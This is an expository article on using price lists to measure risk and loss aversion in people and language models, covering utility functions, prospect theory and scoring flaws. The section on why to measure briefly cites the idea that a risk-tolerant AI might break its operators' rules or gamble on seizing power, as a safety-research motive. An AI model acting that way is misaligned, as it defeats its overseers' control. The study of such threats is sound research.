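# Measuring risk and loss aversion in language models with certainty-equivalent price lists, and the trouble with turning switch points into CRRA coefficients

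## Gambles, certainty equivalents and what a risk attitude is

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain one that is as good or better on average. Economists measure it by offering people choices between gambles and sure amounts of money, often in a multiple price list, a table in which one option stays fixed while the other improves from row to row. The row where a respondent switches from one option to the other, called the switch point, shows roughly what the gamble is worth to that respondent. Researchers now give the same lists to large language models and report the answers in terms that economists developed for people. How well those terms fit a language model is an open question, and the answer depends on what the terms mean.

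### One gamble

A coin flip that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value (EV) of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by probability. Its certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount that a respondent finds exactly as good as the flip, so it can differ between respondents. Someone who would rather flip than take $3.90, but would rather take $4.10 than flip, has a certainty equivalent of about $4. The risk premium is EV minus CE, here about $1, and it measures how much average payoff the person would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

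A respondent whose certainty equivalent is below $5 is risk-averse and has a positive premium. A respondent whose certainty equivalent is exactly $5 is risk-neutral, and one whose certainty equivalent is higher, say $6, is risk-seeking and has a negative premium. Papers differ on the sign of the premium. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so its risk-averse models have negative premiums. Readers need to flip the sign of its figures before comparing them with premiums calculated as above.

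Risk aversion comes in degrees. A risk-averse respondent still gambles when the sure amount is below their certainty equivalent, so the person with a certainty equivalent of $4 turns down a sure $3.

### Curved utility

The standard explanation for accepting less than the average is that extra money matters less the more of it one has. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is to the agent, and the agent picks the option with the highest average utility. Suppose utility is the square root of the dollar amount. Then $10 has a utility of 3.16, nothing has a utility of 0, and the flip averages 1.58. A sure $2.50 also has a utility of 1.58, so the agent's certainty equivalent is $2.50 and its premium is $2.50. An agent is risk averse if its utility graph flattens as the amount rises, as the square root does, risk neutral if the graph is a straight line,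 and risk seeking if the graph gets steeper.

To compare agents' risk aversion, economists divide the second derivative of the utility function, u″, by its slope, u′. Dividing by the slope matters because doubling every utility doubles u″ but changes no choice. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, related such a measure to the risk premium. Economists still use two versions. Absolute risk aversion is −u″(x)/u′(x), and relative risk aversion is that quantity times x. One family of utility functions holds absolute risk aversion constant, and another holds relative risk aversion constant.

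Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) has the form

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

with the natural logarithm in its place when r = 1. The coefficient r is 0 for a risk-neutral agent and rises with aversion; the square root is the case r = 0.5. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has the form

u(x) = −e^(−αx), which gives CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)],

where X is the gamble's random payoff and E takes the average. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through the case of α = 0.01 per dollar and even odds of $100 or nothing. The average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.684, and the certainty equivalent comes to about $38.

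At any single stake the two families can look identical. They come apart when all the payoffs grow, as these certainty equivalents for an even chance of a prize or nothing show:

| Prize | EV | CRRA, r = 0.5 | CARA, α = 0.01 | CARA, α = 0.244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $4.88 | $2.50 |
| $100 | $50 | $25 | $37.99 | $2.84 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $250 | $69.31 | $2.84 |

Under CRRA, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten. The factor of ten comes out of the power function as a constant and cancels, so the agent gives up the same share of the average payoff at every scale. Under CARA, α and x enter only as a product, so scaling payoffs up by 20 is equivalent to making the agent 20 times as risk-averse over the original payoffs, as Holt and Laury (2002) point out in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. In the last column, a CARA agent that agrees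 with the square-root agent about the $10 flip will trade an even chance of $1,000 for less than $3. For any α, the certainty equivalent of an even chance stays below ln 2/α, however large the prize.

The families also differ in how wealth affects the risk premium. A CARA agent requires the same premium for a given gamble whether it is rich or poor, because existing wealth multiplies every utility by the same factor. A CRRA agent's premium depends on its wealth. If x stands for total wealth and the square-root agent already owns $1,000, its certainty equivalent for the $10 flip rises to $4.99, close to the risk-neutral $5. Experimenters who fit CRRA to price lists usually apply the formula only to the experiment's payoffs, as Holt and Laury did. An r of 0.5 from a $10 list therefore describes someone who treats the $10 as if it were all the money they had. The coefficients also differ in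 units, because r is a pure number, while α is per dollar and changes if the payoffs are in cents or game tokens.

### Prospect theory

Curved utility is only one possible reason for a premium. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, prefer to treat a risk attitude as separate from how much the agent values each outcome. Someone may refuse a gamble because extra money is of little use to her, or because she puts special weight on the worst case, and an observer can't tell which from the refusal alone. As evidence that curvature can't fully explain risk attitudes, they cite a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1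 million. If u(1), u(5) and u(0) are the utilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing, the first preference requires 0.11 u(1) to exceed 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function of any shape can satisfy both.

Prospect theory is the best-known alternative. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of final wealth. The value function flattens as gains or losses grow, which makes people cautious over gains and risk seeking over losses. It is also steeper for losses, so a loss weighs more than an equal gain, by a factor λ. This is called loss aversion. People also replace probabilities with decision weights that are too high for rare events and too low for most others.

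Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these pieces from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median λ was 2.25. The median value function for gains was x^0.88, only slightly curved, and the weighting function for gains was

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ), with a median γ of 0.61.

For the $10 flip, this formula gives heads a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5, and the certainty equivalent is about $3.74. With the same value function and undistorted probabilities it would be $4.55, so roughly 45 cents of the $1.26 premium comes from curvature and 81 cents from probability weighting. An experimenter who saw only the $3.74 could not separate the two, and she would overstate the curvature if she attributed the whole premium to it.

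### Two lists under one name

Papers use the name "multiple price list" for two different designs. Holt and Laury's has ten rows, each a choice between two gambles. In every row, Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of the higher payoff is the same for both options within a row and rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. A's expected payoff is $1.17 higher than B's in the first row, but by the fifth row B's is 18 cents higher. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A four times and then B, while a risk-averse person stays with A for longer. Holt and Laury count the choices of A, the safer option, and convert that count into a range for r. Four safe choices fit an r between −0.15 and 0.15, and six fit an r between 0.41 and 0.68.

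In a certainty-equivalent list, the gamble is the same on every row and only the sure amount changes. For the $10 flip, nine rows might offer $1 to $9 in $1 steps. Someone who chooses the flip in the first four rows and the money from the fifth row on has a certainty equivalent between $4 and $5. Tversky and Kahneman used an early form of this method. A computer showed each student a gamble beside seven sure amounts, then seven more in a narrower range around the point where the student had switched. They took the certainty equivalent to be the midpoint between the highest amount the student rejected and the lowest the student accepted in the second set.

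Confusion between the designs is easy to find in published papers. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, clearly describe a certainty-equivalent list but credit Holt and Laury with popularising it. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise cite Holt and Laury for experiments in which the safe option always pays a guaranteed amount. Echenique and Prasad also write utility as x^σ, where σ equals 1 − r, so a higher σ means less risk aversion.

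A certainty-equivalent list gives an amount of money with no assumption about utility, whereas a count of safe choices is little guide to the size of a respondent's risk aversion until someone picks a utility function. Probability weighting also affects the two methods differently. Holt and Laury's rows run through the whole range of probabilities, and a respondent who misweights them will do so by a different amount on each row. An even-odds certainty-equivalent list uses a single probability throughout, but every row compares a sure amount with a gamble, and people give disproportionate weight to the step from near-certainty to certainty.

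With human subjects, the experimenter in either design normally draws one row at random and pays the subject according to the choice made there. Since any row might be drawn, the subject does best to answer each as if it were the only question.

### The language model as respondent

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out the mechanics in terms that economists already use. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

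P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

and the software draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The setting τ is the temperature. Suppose the answer must be A for the gamble or B for the sure amount, and A's logit is one unit higher. Leaving all other tokens aside, A comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero.

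Economists have long used the same formula for human choice, with utilities in place of logits. They must infer a person's utilities from the person's choices. Buchanan and Foster could read the logits directly in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, but for closed commercial models they relied on repeated answers, as economists do with people. The shared formula does not guarantee that logits behave like a stable preference, and Buchanan and Foster treat that as something to test.

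Repeating a question is more useful with a model than with a person, who remembers having answered before. An experimenter can ask a model the same question in a fresh conversation as often as the budget allows. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models an even chance of 20 game tokens or none against sure amounts from 5 to 15, and repeated each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model chooses the two options equally often. The 50 runs show how much one model's answers vary, but they can't be treated as 50 respondents because they give no information about how other models would answer.

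The model may also write out its reasoning before it answers. Buchanan and Foster prevented this by limiting the answer to a single token, a restriction they liken to fast, intuitive judgement in people. Mikaelson and colleagues tested some models both with and without written reasoning. Anything a model writes before answering becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. If it has just worked out that half of 20 is 10, for example, that input already includes the gamble's expected value.

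The prompt can even assign the model an identity. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had a model play a gambling game with no assigned identity, then as a man called Joseph and as a woman called Kelly. A measured risk attitude therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

The model also normally earns nothing for its answers. Mikaelson and colleagues say they were not trying to convince the models that the tokens would ever arrive. Researchers dispute how far unpaid answers can stand in for paid ones even with people, and Holt and Laury found a clear gap between the two at high stakes. A model's answers are harder still to interpret, because nobody knows what $10 would be worth to it, if anything.

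### Why measure it

In a Gallup survey of 5,075 US adults in spring 2026, about one in five of those who had sought financial advice over the past year had turned to AI (The Commercial Record, *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It*, 2026). Buchanan and Foster add that models now negotiate for clients as well as advise households, and that a client cannot specify her preferences in advance for every decision. The model's default attitude determines the choices that her instructions don't cover.

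Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners who both value a fashionable restaurant at more than twice a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One diner tries for it, and the other books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would not know which restaurant to choose for either of them. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that reckless agents could do serious harm for which nobody is clearly accountable.

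Risk attitudes also matter for safety. Mikaelson and colleagues note that a risk-tolerant AI might break its operators' rules if the possible gain were large enough. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to be risk-averse so that a system with bad goals would prefer modest, reliable pay to a gamble on seizing power. They suggest that companies could start by measuring how risk-averse their AIs already are.

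## How the price lists are built for gains, losses and mixed gambles

The designer of a certainty-equivalent list chooses a gamble, a set of sure amounts and a rule for turning the answers into a number, and all three choices affect the result. The lists in *Is it All Connected?* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2015) are a useful example because they cover gains, losses and mixtures of the two. Dean and Ortoleva gave them to 190 people recruited at Brown University, as part of a study of eleven economic behaviours, including impatience and trust. The journal version is *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2019). In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the same lists to 2,058 US adults and published the wording and most of the amounts.

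### Three lists for gains

Each gain list has one gamble with even odds. The gambles pay $6 or $0, $8 or $2, and $10 or $0, so their expected values are $3, $5 and $5. On every row, the respondent either keeps the gamble or exchanges it for a sure amount. The sure amounts in the $8/$2 list are $2 higher than those in the $6/$0 list, and the $10/$0 list uses the same amounts as the $8/$2 list.

Toubia and colleagues take the certainty equivalent (CE) to be the lowest sure amount a person accepts. The score for a list is the risk premium as a share of the expected value (EV), or (EV − CE)/EV, and a person's overall score is the average across lists. The table gives the score for each row on which someone might first choose the sure amount.

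| Row | Sure amount, $6/$0 list | Score | Sure amount, $8/$2 and $10/$0 lists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0.83 | $2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | $1.00 | 0.67 | $3.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | $1.25 | 0.58 | $3.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | $1.50 | 0.50 | $3.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | $1.75 | 0.42 | $3.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | $2.00 | 0.33 | $4.00 | 0.20 |
| 7 | $2.25 | 0.25 | $4.25 | 0.15 |
| 8 | $2.50 | 0.17 | $4.50 | 0.10 |
| 9 | $2.75 | 0.08 | $4.75 | 0.05 |
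| 10 | $3.00 | 0 | $5.00 | 0 |
| 11 | $3.25 | −0.08 | $5.25 | −0.05 |
| 12 | $3.50 | −0.17 | $5.50 | −0.10 |
| 13 | $4.00 | −0.33 | $6.00 | −0.20 |
| 14 | $5.00 | −0.67 | $7.00 | −0.40 |

Someone who first takes the money at $2.75 in the $6/$0 list, $4.50 in the $8/$2 list and $4.25 in the $10/$0 list scores 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15, for an average of 0.11. Dean and Ortoleva chose this kind of score over an estimate of curvature because it doesn't depend on any particular utility function.

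The lists measure mild risk aversion much more finely than risk seeking. Nine of the fourteen rows offer less than the expected value and only four offer more. The steps are 25 cents in the middle and as much as $1 at the top, where moving one row changes the $6/$0 score from −0.33 to −0.67.

The word "exchange" also matters because it makes the lists measure a selling price. Dean and Ortoleva told people that the gamble was theirs, then offered to swap it for money. In a separate block, they gave people an extra $10 and offered to sell them the same gambles. Selling prices exceeded buying prices by an average of 14.2% of the expected value, whereas the average risk premium in the selling lists was only 5.4%. The premium would have been roughly 20% if they had calculated it from the buying prices.

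### What the score leaves out

The lowest accepted amount is an upper bound on the certainty equivalent, so using it makes people look less risk-averse than they are. If someone keeps the $6/$0 gamble at $2.50 and gives it up at $2.75, the rule gives a certainty equivalent of $2.75 and a score of 0.08, although the true score could be as high as 0.17. Using the midpoint between the two amounts, as Tversky and Kahneman did, would add about 0.03 to the average score of anyone who switches in the 25-cent steps of all three lists.

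A risk-neutral person may not score exactly zero, because they are indifferent between the $6/$0 gamble and a sure $3 and could choose either. Taking the $3 gives a score of 0, but keeping the gamble on that row and taking $3.25 on the next gives −0.08, which looks like risk seeking.

If someone chooses the gamble on every row, or the money on every row, the list gives only a lower or upper bound on their certainty equivalent, and the scoring rule drops the list. Dean and Ortoleva also discarded lists in which people switched more than once. They had risk scores for 161 of their 190 subjects.

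Dropping lists can distort the average. The $10/$0 list starts at $2.50, which is the certainty equivalent for an agent with square-root utility. A more risk-averse agent will take the sure amount on all fourteen rows, so the list is dropped, even though the agent's score on it would have been at least 0.50. The overall score then comes from the other two lists and is likely to be too low.

Toubia and colleagues report that the 2,058 adults had a mean risk score of 0.12, a median of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.24, with scores ranging from −0.67 to 0.83. The lowest and highest scores are those for the last and first rows of the $6/$0 list. An average over three lists could only fall between −0.49 and 0.61, so some people's scores must be based on fewer lists than others'. The dataset's summary figures combine the two kinds of score.

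The top score raises another doubt, because it requires someone to take a sure 50 cents on the first row. If that person also took the money on every later row, they never switched and the list should have been dropped. So either Toubia and colleagues kept some lists without a switch, or the person switched back to the gamble on a later row, which Dean and Ortoleva's rule would have caught.

The Brown subjects had a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.11, both about half as large as in Twin-2K-500. It is hard to say why, because the samples, the rules for discarding lists and the incentives all differ. Dean and Ortoleva drew two of about fifty questions for each subject and paid out one row from each, whereas participants in Twin-2K-500 earned flat fees totaling $37 whatever they chose.

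### Losses

The three loss lists mirror the gain lists. In one, the gamble is an even chance of losing $6 or nothing, and the alternative is a sure loss that shrinks from row to row. The appendix to *Twin-2K-500* does not list the sure losses. If they mirror the gains exactly, they run from $5 down to 50 cents.

The expected value of this gamble is −$3. Someone who would rather gamble than lose $2.75 for sure, but would rather lose $2.50 than gamble, has a certainty equivalent between −$2.75 and −$2.50. That is higher than the expected value, so the risk premium is negative and the person is risk-seeking. Someone who would accept a sure loss of $3.50 to be rid of the gamble is risk-averse.

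Applied to losses, the gain formula would label the risk-seeking person risk-averse, because dividing a negative premium by an expected value of −$3 gives a positive score. *Unbiased assessment of disease surveillance utilities*, a study that used gambles over features of disease surveillance such as timeliness, instead uses (CE − EV)/EV for losses. This is equivalent to dividing the premium by the absolute value of the expected value, so a positive score means risk aversion for both gains and losses.

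Comparing the gain and loss lists shows whether a person's risk attitude reverses, as prospect theory predicts. A person who values the $6/$0 gamble at $2.60 and the −$6/$0 gamble at −$2.60 fits this prediction, since the risk premium is 40 cents for gains and −40 cents for losses. An expected-utility agent whose utility function is concave throughout would have a positive premium on both lists.

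Price lists that use only 50% chances would not show how risk attitudes change with probability. In the disease-surveillance study, people were risk-averse about small probabilities of a large loss and became risk-seeking as the probability grew, with the opposite pattern for gains.

What the loss lists cannot measure is loss aversion. If v(y) is the value of gaining y dollars, the value of losing them is −λv(y). A sure loss of c is then exactly as bad as an even chance of losing $6 when

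−λv(c) = −0.5 λv(6).

In the loss lists, λ appears on both sides and cancels. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will give the same answers as one who weighs them ten times as heavily, if v has the same shape for both people. The gain lists don't involve λ.

### Mixed gambles

To measure loss aversion, a list has to set a gain against a loss. In the mixed list, one option is $0 for certain and the other is a gamble with a 50% chance of losing $8 and a 50% chance of winning x, where x rises from $7 to $20 in steps of $1. Here the gamble is the option that improves, so a typical respondent starts with the sure $0 and goes over to the gamble further down. With equal weight on the two halves, the respondent is indifferent when

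v(x) = λv(8).

If v is a straight line, λ is x/8. A person who starts to gamble when the prize is about $8 has a λ of about 1 and no loss aversion, and one who starts at $16 has a λ of about 2. The fourteen rows cover values of λ from 0.875 to 2.5.

That range is narrower when v is curved. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median λ of 2.25, a value function of x^0.88 with the same curvature for losses, and no distortion of probabilities would require a prize of $20.10. They would refuse the gamble on every row, so their answers would show only that they need more than $20.

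A mixed list is not enough by itself to measure loss aversion. A person may refuse an even chance of winning $12 or losing $8 because they weigh losses more heavily than gains, or because they dislike uncertainty of any kind. Dean and Ortoleva describe the behavioural sign of loss aversion as greater risk aversion for mixed gambles than for gambles with only gains or only losses. They therefore use the other lists to estimate the curvature for gains and for losses first, then attribute to λ any extra weight on losses needed to explain the mixed answers. Loss aversion is the only one of their measures that assumes a particular utility function, which they accepted because methods without such an assumption need many more choices.

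Dean and Ortoleva used three mixed gambles, with losses of $6, $8 and $10. Toubia and colleagues kept only the one with the $8 loss, so a careless answer has a larger effect on λ in their data because there are no other mixed lists to average it out. Participants received flat fees, so nobody who accepted the gamble could lose any money.

### Price lists as text

The human participants saw a picture of each gamble, with a probability scale and a box for each outcome. Toubia and colleagues collected the answers to build digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that is given a person's earlier survey answers, including the price lists, and prompted to answer new questions as that person would. Because the prompts are text, Toubia and colleagues replaced the pictures with verbal descriptions.

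The printed description of the $6/$0 gamble mistakenly labels the second box "$3" instead of "$0". If the prompts have the same label, they describe two incompatible gambles. The worst outcome of the pictured gamble is $3, so a person who took $2.75 instead of the gamble would appear to have chosen less money than it was certain to pay. A model that took the description literally could easily treat that person as confused.

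The risk scores in Twin-2K-500 all come from the human participants. The models in this study answered 88 held-out questions on classic judgement biases and on buying products at various prices, but did not fill in the price lists. The participants' final survey repeated only the held-out questions, so the dataset can't show how stable their risk scores are.

One held-out task, a version of the Allais problem, did involve risk. Every twin chose the safer option, while the human participants were much more divided. Each twin's prompt contained a full record of one person's choices between gambles and sure money, but the differences between those records had no visible effect on this choice.

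Asking a model to fill in a list with its own choices is a separate exercise, and the experimenter must decide how to present the list as text. Human participants see all fourteen rows together and are told that one option gets better further down, which encourages them to switch only once. A model can receive the whole table or one row at a time, with either option first. The prompt can also include help that the human lists do not. In a test with dollar gambles, for instance, Mikaelson and colleagues state the gamble's expected value in the prompt.

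### One row at a time

In their main task, which uses the 20-or-0 token gamble, Mikaelson and colleagues present each row as a separate question. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game, describes the two options, and instructs it to work out internally which is better for it and reply with a single letter. The prompt doesn't indicate that other sure amounts exist, because Mikaelson and colleagues didn't want the range of amounts to serve as a reference point. Separate questions also let them check whether the model's answers are consistent when it has no table to help it line them up. Unlike the human lists, the prompt presents neither option as something the model already owns.

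They also counterbalance the order, so the sure amount and the gamble come first equally often. A model that always picks the first option would seem extremely risk-averse if the sure amount always came first, and extremely risk-seeking if the gamble always did. With counterbalancing, it takes the sure amount half the time on every row, and the lack of any trend across rows reveals the habit.

With eleven sure amounts and 50 repeats, one list takes 550 answers. Each row gives a percentage instead of a single choice, and Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the percentages. In terms of the sure amount x, it has the form

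P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x))).

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −β₀/β₁. For example, if β₀ = −9.3 and β₁ = 1, the certainty equivalent is 9.3, and the model takes the sure amount 43% of the time at 9 tokens and 67% of the time at 10. When a model's answers vary like this, the percentages can show where between two rows the certainty equivalent falls, which can't be learned from a person completing the list once.

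For their comparison across many scenarios, Mikaelson and colleagues discard some results, much as Dean and Ortoleva did. They discard a result if the model becomes clearly less likely to take the sure amount as the amount rises, or if the estimated certainty equivalent is at the end of the list. They also discard results where the model takes the lowest sure amount or gambles against the highest, which they treat as failing to do the task. That last check would not work for Dean and Ortoleva's gain lists, because every sure amount in them lies strictly between the gamble's two payoffs. Someone who takes 50 cents over an even chance of $6 might really prefer it.

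### The tie at 10 tokens

The 20-or-0 gamble has an expected value of 10 tokens, and 10 is also one of the sure amounts. A risk-neutral model should gamble against 5 to 9 tokens and take the sure amount from 11 to 15. At 10 it has no reason to prefer either option, and what it does there determines its measured certainty equivalent:

| Choice at the tie | Certainty equivalent | (EV − CE)/EV |
|---|---|---|
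| Always the sure 10 | about 9.5 | 0.05 |
| Each option half the time | 10 | 0 |
| Always the gamble | about 10.5 | −0.05 |

The 9.5 is partly a product of the fitting method. If a model never takes 9 tokens and always takes 10, a very steep curve can cross 50% anywhere between the two and still match the data. Mikaelson and colleagues add a small penalty on large coefficients to stabilise the fit, which puts the crossing near the middle of the gap. Several current models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, have a certainty equivalent of 9.50 when they play for themselves, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. That interval covers nearly the whole gap between the two rows, so the data cannot distinguish a risk-neutral model that takes the money at the tie from a slightly risk-averse one that values the gamble at 9.3.

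Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. When they trace OpenAI's models across generations, they describe a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as "perfect risk neutrality". In a later test with bare dollar gambles, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are again half a step below the expected value, but there they call both models mildly risk-averse. Risk neutrality is more plausible for a model that switches this sharply, since taking the sure amount at an exact tie doesn't lower its average payoff, but a premium of half a step is weak evidence for either interpretation.

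The way a model handles the tie can't explain larger departures from risk neutrality, such as the certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens (interval 7.86 to 8.11) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has when it chooses on behalf of a person. Smaller steps also reduce the problem. In the test where Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes, they used 41 sure amounts spaced at 2.5% of the expected value, which reduces the possible shift in the score from 0.05 to about 0.01. Leaving out the tie would be even simpler. If the token list went straight from 9 to 11, a risk-neutral model would switch between those rows, and its estimated certainty equivalent would be about 10.

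## Dividing by the expected value, and other ways to compare scores

A risk premium of $1 is a fifth of the average payoff of a coin flip for $10, but a five-hundredth of the average for a $1,000 flip. Someone who gives up $1 in both cases is noticeably cautious about the first flip and close to risk-neutral about the second. Comparing a raw premium of two tokens with one of two dollars also requires knowing what a token is worth to the respondent, and Mikaelson and colleagues chose tokens partly because tokens have no established exchange value.

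A raw premium can be good enough within a single experiment. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a study of social decisions, compares each participant's premiums in a "Solo" condition and a "Social" one. To compare premiums across gambles, researchers usually divide them by the expected value. This cancels both the unit and the size of the stake, so a certainty equivalent of $4 for the $10 flip, $400 for the $1,000 flip or 8 tokens for the 20-token gamble gives the same score, 0.20.

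Dividing by EV puts scores from different stakes on the same scale, but a respondent's score can still depend on the stake. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 scores about 0.02 on an even chance of $10, 0.24 on $100 and 0.86 on $1,000, although its utility function never changes. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) reports an experiment in which the stake affected both the size and the sign of people's relative premium, even with the probability held fixed. Several of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became more cautious as the stakes rose.

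### Gambles with different spreads

A respondent who understands the task will value a gamble between its lowest and highest payoffs. With even odds, the expected value is halfway between them, so the premium can't be larger than half the gap between the payoffs, which is also the gamble's standard deviation, σ. The EV-normalised score must therefore lie between −σ/EV and +σ/EV. These limits are ±1 for the $10/$0 gamble and ±0.6 for the $8/$2 gamble.

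Suppose someone's certainty equivalent is $4 both for a gamble between $0 and $10 and for one between $2 and $8. Both gambles have an expected value of $5, so the score is 0.20 each time. The position of the $4 between the two payoffs, written u in the literature and unrelated to the utility function, is 0.40 for the first gamble and 0.33 for the second. The person gave up $1 of expected value each time, which is a fifth of the $5 they could have given up on the first gamble and a third of the $3 they could have given up on the second. The second answer is also more cautious under the CRRA formula, with an r of 1 against about 0.24.

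Experimenters studying people can usually avoid the problem by using one family of gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues could not, because they also put gambles into short scenarios whose payoffs had to be plausible. In one, a school superintendent chooses between a curriculum with a sure average test score and another that could raise or lower it. In others, the model chooses how many decisions it may make without human review, or how many users it will serve. The relative spread, σ/EV, varies about sixfold across their gambles.

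| Even-odds gamble | EV | σ | Highest possible score | u at a score of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores: 82 or 58 | 70 | 12 | 0.17 | out of reach |
| Answer accuracy: 95% or 60% | 77.5 | 17.5 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| $8 or $2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Independent decisions per 100: 80 or 10 | 45 | 35 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Monthly users: 50 million or 2 million | 26 million | 24 million | 0.92 | 0.39 |
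| $10 or $0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Mikaelson and colleagues plot the premiums for all the scenarios in one chart as percentages of EV, and they count a model as risk-averse when it gives up more than 20%. They recommend drawing only coarse conclusions from the chart because the scenarios use different currencies, but the unequal spreads are also a problem. No model could count as risk-averse about the test scores, even if it preferred a sure 58 to the gamble, but a fairly mild preference for the sure option is enough to count as risk-averse about the number of users.

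Dean and Ortoleva, and Toubia and colleagues, average scores over gambles, which introduces the same problem. A premium of 50 cents adds 0.17 to the total on the $6/$0 list but only 0.10 on the $8/$2 and $10/$0 lists. This does little harm when the aim is to rank people who have all completed the same three lists, but it does more when some people's averages are missing a list.

### Variance, standard deviation and range

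Since spread causes the trouble, an obvious response is to divide by some measure of it. Mikaelson and colleagues considered three.

The premium divided by the variance, σ², has the best theoretical pedigree. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed that for small gambles

premium ≈ ½ A σ²,

where A is the agent's absolute risk aversion. As *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) explains, the result combines two Taylor approximations, one for the utility of the certainty equivalent and one for the average utility of the gamble. Giving up a small premium costs the agent roughly the premium times the slope of its utility function. Facing the gamble instead of its average costs roughly half the variance times the curvature. At the certainty equivalent the two costs are equal, and dividing by the slope gives the formula. Twice the premium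 over the variance should therefore recover A.

*Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) describes these as local approximations, and they fail badly outside their range. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01 and an even chance of $100, the formula gives a premium of $12.50, close to the true premium of $12.01. For an even chance of $1,000, it gives $1,250, which is more than the agent could win, while the true premium is $431. An experimenter who used the formula to infer risk aversion from the true premium would get about a third of the real value. Many of the gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests are just as wide relative to their expected value. The ratio also depends on the unit of currency. With a certainty equivalent of $4, it is 0.11 per dollar for the $8/$2 gamble and 0.04 per dollar for the $10/$0 gamble, and both numbers shrink a hundredfold if the payoffs are in cents.

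Dividing EV − CE by σ gives a pure number, κ, which is 0.33 for the $8/$2 gamble and 0.20 for the $10/$0 gamble. Since CE = EV − κσ, κ is the rate at which the respondent trades average payoff for less spread. It has the same form as the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's excess return by its standard deviation. Mikaelson and colleagues base their case for κ on a result about families of gambles that differ only in location and scale, not on this resemblance. An even-odds gamble pays either EV + σ or EV − σ, so EV and σ describe it completely.

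The third candidate, u, turns out to be κ in another form. Let L be the lower payoff and H the higher one, so that

u = (CE − L)/(H − L).

With even odds, L = EV − σ and H − L = 2σ. The certainty equivalent is EV minus the premium, RP. Substituting all three gives

u = (EV − RP − EV + σ)/2σ = ½ − RP/(2σ) = ½ − κ/2.

A risk-neutral respondent has a u of 0.5, and a risk-averse one is below it. Unlike the Arrow–Pratt formula, this is exact for gambles of any width. Solving for RP and dividing by EV gives the conversion to the other score, with s standing for the relative spread σ/EV:

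RP/EV = 2s(0.5 − u).

The two scores can give very different impressions of the same answers. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a u of 0.19 on a narrow gamble (s = 0.15) and 0.16 on a wide one (s = 1), both with an expected value of $200. Although u hardly changed, the premium rose from 9% to 68% of the expected value.

Mikaelson and colleagues use the share of EV when every gamble in a comparison has the same relative spread, and u when spreads differ. By the conversion formula, the two scores put the answers in the same order when the spread is the same, and the share of EV is easier to read. They use it for the token gamble, where s is 1, and for the study of stakes, where s is always 0.5. The chart of scenarios breaks this rule, and a reader can easily break it too by comparing percentages between the token gamble and the study of stakes, because a premium of 10%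 means a u of 0.45 in the first but 0.40 in the second.

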